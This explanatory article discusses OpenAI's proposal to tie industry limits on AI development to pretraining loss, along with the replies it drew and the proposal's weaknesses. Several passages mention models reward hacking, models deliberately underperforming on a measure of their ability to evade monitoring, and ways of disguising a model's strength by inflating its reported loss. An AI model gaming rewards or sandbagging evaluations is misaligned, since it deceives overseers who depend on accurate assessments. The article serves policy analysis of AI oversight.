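|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
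| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown, but "transformative" |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the older rate.

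Capability kept improving during the years when pretraining loss barely fell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they came almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Post-training consists mainly of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results.

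The recent acceleration could be partly an artefact. Toby Ord, who devised the formula for inference scaling, suspects that the measurement explains the shape of the curve, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but does not rule it out.

### The limits proposed

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Each limit would come with a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors (tools that check the reasoning a model writes down before it answers). Once developers reached the milestone, they could move to the next limit. He also wants them to agree on how to evaluate models and test one another's arguments that a model is safe.

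He considers the matter urgent because of results in mathematics. KIberblick reports that when OpenAI's staff switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that monitoring might not keep up.

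The post does not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, observes. It also admits four weaknesses:

- Companies measure loss on different data, so their figures are not directly comparable.
- A loss figure does not tell anyone which tasks a model can do.
- Loss does not register improvements made after pretraining, including the training that teaches models to reason.
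- Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

The unknown floor makes it hard to space out successive limits. If no model could get below 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss. If the floor were 0.40, the same step would remove only 22 per cent. The step is the same size on OpenAI's scale in both cases, but its effect on what the model can do might be very different.

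Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the post on the day it appeared and hoped the whole field would agree on common limits. Mowshowitz quotes him as adding that AI companies had already agreed, under the White House Accords, to establish safety standards, and that a discussion of perplexity could help with this. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits in many possible schemes to pace AI. She was glad that OpenAI had published its figures and hoped other companies would too.

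### What loss does better than compute

A ceiling on training operations gets weaker as algorithms improve, and inspectors can adjust it only if they learn the developer's methods. A limit on pretraining loss needs no such adjustment, because if a new pretraining method produces a better model from the same number of operations, the loss falls, and an inspector can see the fall without knowing how the developer achieved it.

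Recent Claude models show how much this could matter. A Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and often far less. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have stopped any of these models.

Loss also has an advantage over capability scores because a developer can measure it repeatedly during pretraining and stop the run as the loss nears the limit, before the finished model exists.

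### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve, which runs from the first Claude model of 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the figure by changing what they train on or how they run the test. A limit would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

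A Japanese summary of his post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the evidence for the first drawback. The scores come from Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
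| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed in 2024 that no model could have a loss below 0.90 on OpenAI's scale, the limit would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. It would also have allowed OpenAI's 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3, which came with almost no change in loss.

These examples make it hard to defend loss as the only limit, but they do less damage to Pachocki's proposal, which combined perplexity with "other measurements" and listed the same weakness. Kaplan's third point is harder to answer. Just as a limit on launchers left both superpowers free to add warheads, a limit on loss would leave companies free to put their best staff and most of their chips into reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to get the reward by cheating or by hiding what it did. Kaplan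 acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial, and that no reliable science of alignment exists yet.

He would track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other companies and keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers. Unlike loss, the second measure concerns whether people could still notice a model misbehaving. A model could make this measure misleading, as it could other test scores, by doing badly on purpose.

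### How much a limit would slow progress

If loss stopped falling, post-training would continue to make models better. Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how fast. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and they ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model on text newer than any of the models' training data, and fitted the equation

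score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the constant c is its yearly rise among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 points, with a 95 per cent range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models had been gaining 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 per cent of the full rate (35 to 75 per cent). The equation accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

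Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years, these models would gain about 14 points instead of 27. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, their time horizons would grow about sevenfold instead of fortyfold, which is much slower but not a pause.

The result also bears on critics' complaint that OpenAI's curve makes recent models look better than they are, because it measures loss on code and developers now train models on more code. Ivanov got much the same answer from code, web text and a miscellaneous mix.

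Ivanov is unsure whether his estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models. The developers of the open models he studied were also free to work on pretraining. Under a cap, companies could only put that effort into post-training, which could then advance faster than it did in his sample. The Sonnet scores also suggest faster progress. Anthropic released those three models between June 2024 and February 2025, and they gained 10 points at nearly the same loss, or about 15 a year. However, models were only then learning to reason at length, which was a one-time jump, and all the models in Ivanov's sample could already do so.

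The error could also go in the other direction. Gains from post-training may depend on pretrained models continuing to improve, in which case those gains would shrink after a year or two at a fixed loss. It is not possible to tell which is right from only nineteen models, all from a period when both kinds of training were improving.

### Making a model look worse

As with capability scores, a ceiling would give companies a reason to make their models look weaker, here by reporting a high loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, and so gives zero probability to any token containing it. Since −ln(p) grows without limit as p approaches zero, a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable.

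An auditor would notice that at once, but a milder version also works. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to certain symbols that make up 2 per cent of the test. Each of those symbols now adds 13.8 to the sum, and the average rises to

0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 13.8 ≈ 0.96

On OpenAI's scale, the model would now look weaker than GPT-4.

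Larsen and his co-authors, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would have auditors read the training code and data. Auditors could also briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. A harder problem is that changes made for honest reasons could also raise the loss, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once or dividing text into tokens in an unusual way. The auditors would then have to decide whether the developer had cheated or just changed its method.

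Observers disagree about how serious this is. In the discussion below Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the worst cases and the companies to improve the rule over time.

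### Why the companies' figures do not compare

OpenAI and Anthropic both report loss per token, but each uses its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic's cuts a text into many more pieces, and smaller pieces are easier to predict. For example, a model that has seen "disarma" can easily predict "ment".

In this invented example, two companies' models predict the same passage of 6,000 characters equally well:

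| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Total loss | 1,170 | 1,170 |
| Loss per character | 0.195 | 0.195 |

A common limit of 0.70 per token would forbid Y's model and leave X plenty of room to improve. Davidmanheim warned that a naive comparison would similarly make Anthropic's models appear closer to any limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard.

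They are right about the arithmetic. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, and Ivanov made this kind of adjustment to compare models from different developers. Even OpenAI's series may need it, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve does not correct for this change.

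Differences in the test text are a bigger obstacle. Code is full of repeated names and closing brackets, so models usually predict it better than prose, and one company's code may be more repetitive than another's. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights. The naval powers made a similar mistake in 1922 by adding up tonnages that each navy had rated by its own method. Unlike those navies, the AI companies have said openly that their figures are in different units.

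A shared test could fix this. It would have to use text that no model had trained on, preferably of several kinds, since Ivanov found that single datasets agreed less well than mixtures. The rules would also have to set how much preceding text a model may use for each prediction, because more context generally lowers the loss. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could produce such a dataset fairly easily.

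Running the test would be more delicate than writing it. The examiner would have to keep the text from the developer beforehand, because the developer could otherwise train its model to do badly on it. The examiner would also need access to both the finished product and the raw pretrained model, which companies rarely release. The results would also have commercial value. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's figures had taken some thought because they show competitors where the company stands.

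Pachocki's post names no adjudicator. Larsen and his co-authors would support even a simple limit on loss if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

### Progress that waits behind the limit

The AI Futures Project considered a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. It judged that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI.

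The main risk it describes is what it calls overhang. A limit on loss stops a company from using better pretraining methods in a large model, but not from discovering them. If researchers keep tripling algorithmic efficiency each year, after two years a company could train as though it had nine times as many chips. It could use that whole gain at once when the limit rose or when it broke the agreement. A thief or a foreign government that stole the methods could use them sooner.

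Other proposals also let progress build up. If companies had to move chips from research to serving customers, they could later move them back. If they had to delay releasing finished models, they would still have those models internally. Larsen and his co-authors argue that a limit with an overhang is still worth having unless the later burst does more harm than the delay did good. Under Pachocki's version, somewhat less progress would build up than under a cap on all capabilities, because companies could keep using improvements in post-training.

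But that freedom also limits how long the delay could last. The group thinks post-training alone may already be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into an AI researcher better than any human. That system could then probably help build even smarter ones without breaching the cap. Any lasting slowdown would therefore have to limit more than pretraining.

The group would view the proposal much more favourably if the companies also limited research into better pretraining methods. Limiting this research would reduce the overhang directly but would be harder to check than a loss figure, since Barnett found that many past innovations needed only a few chips.
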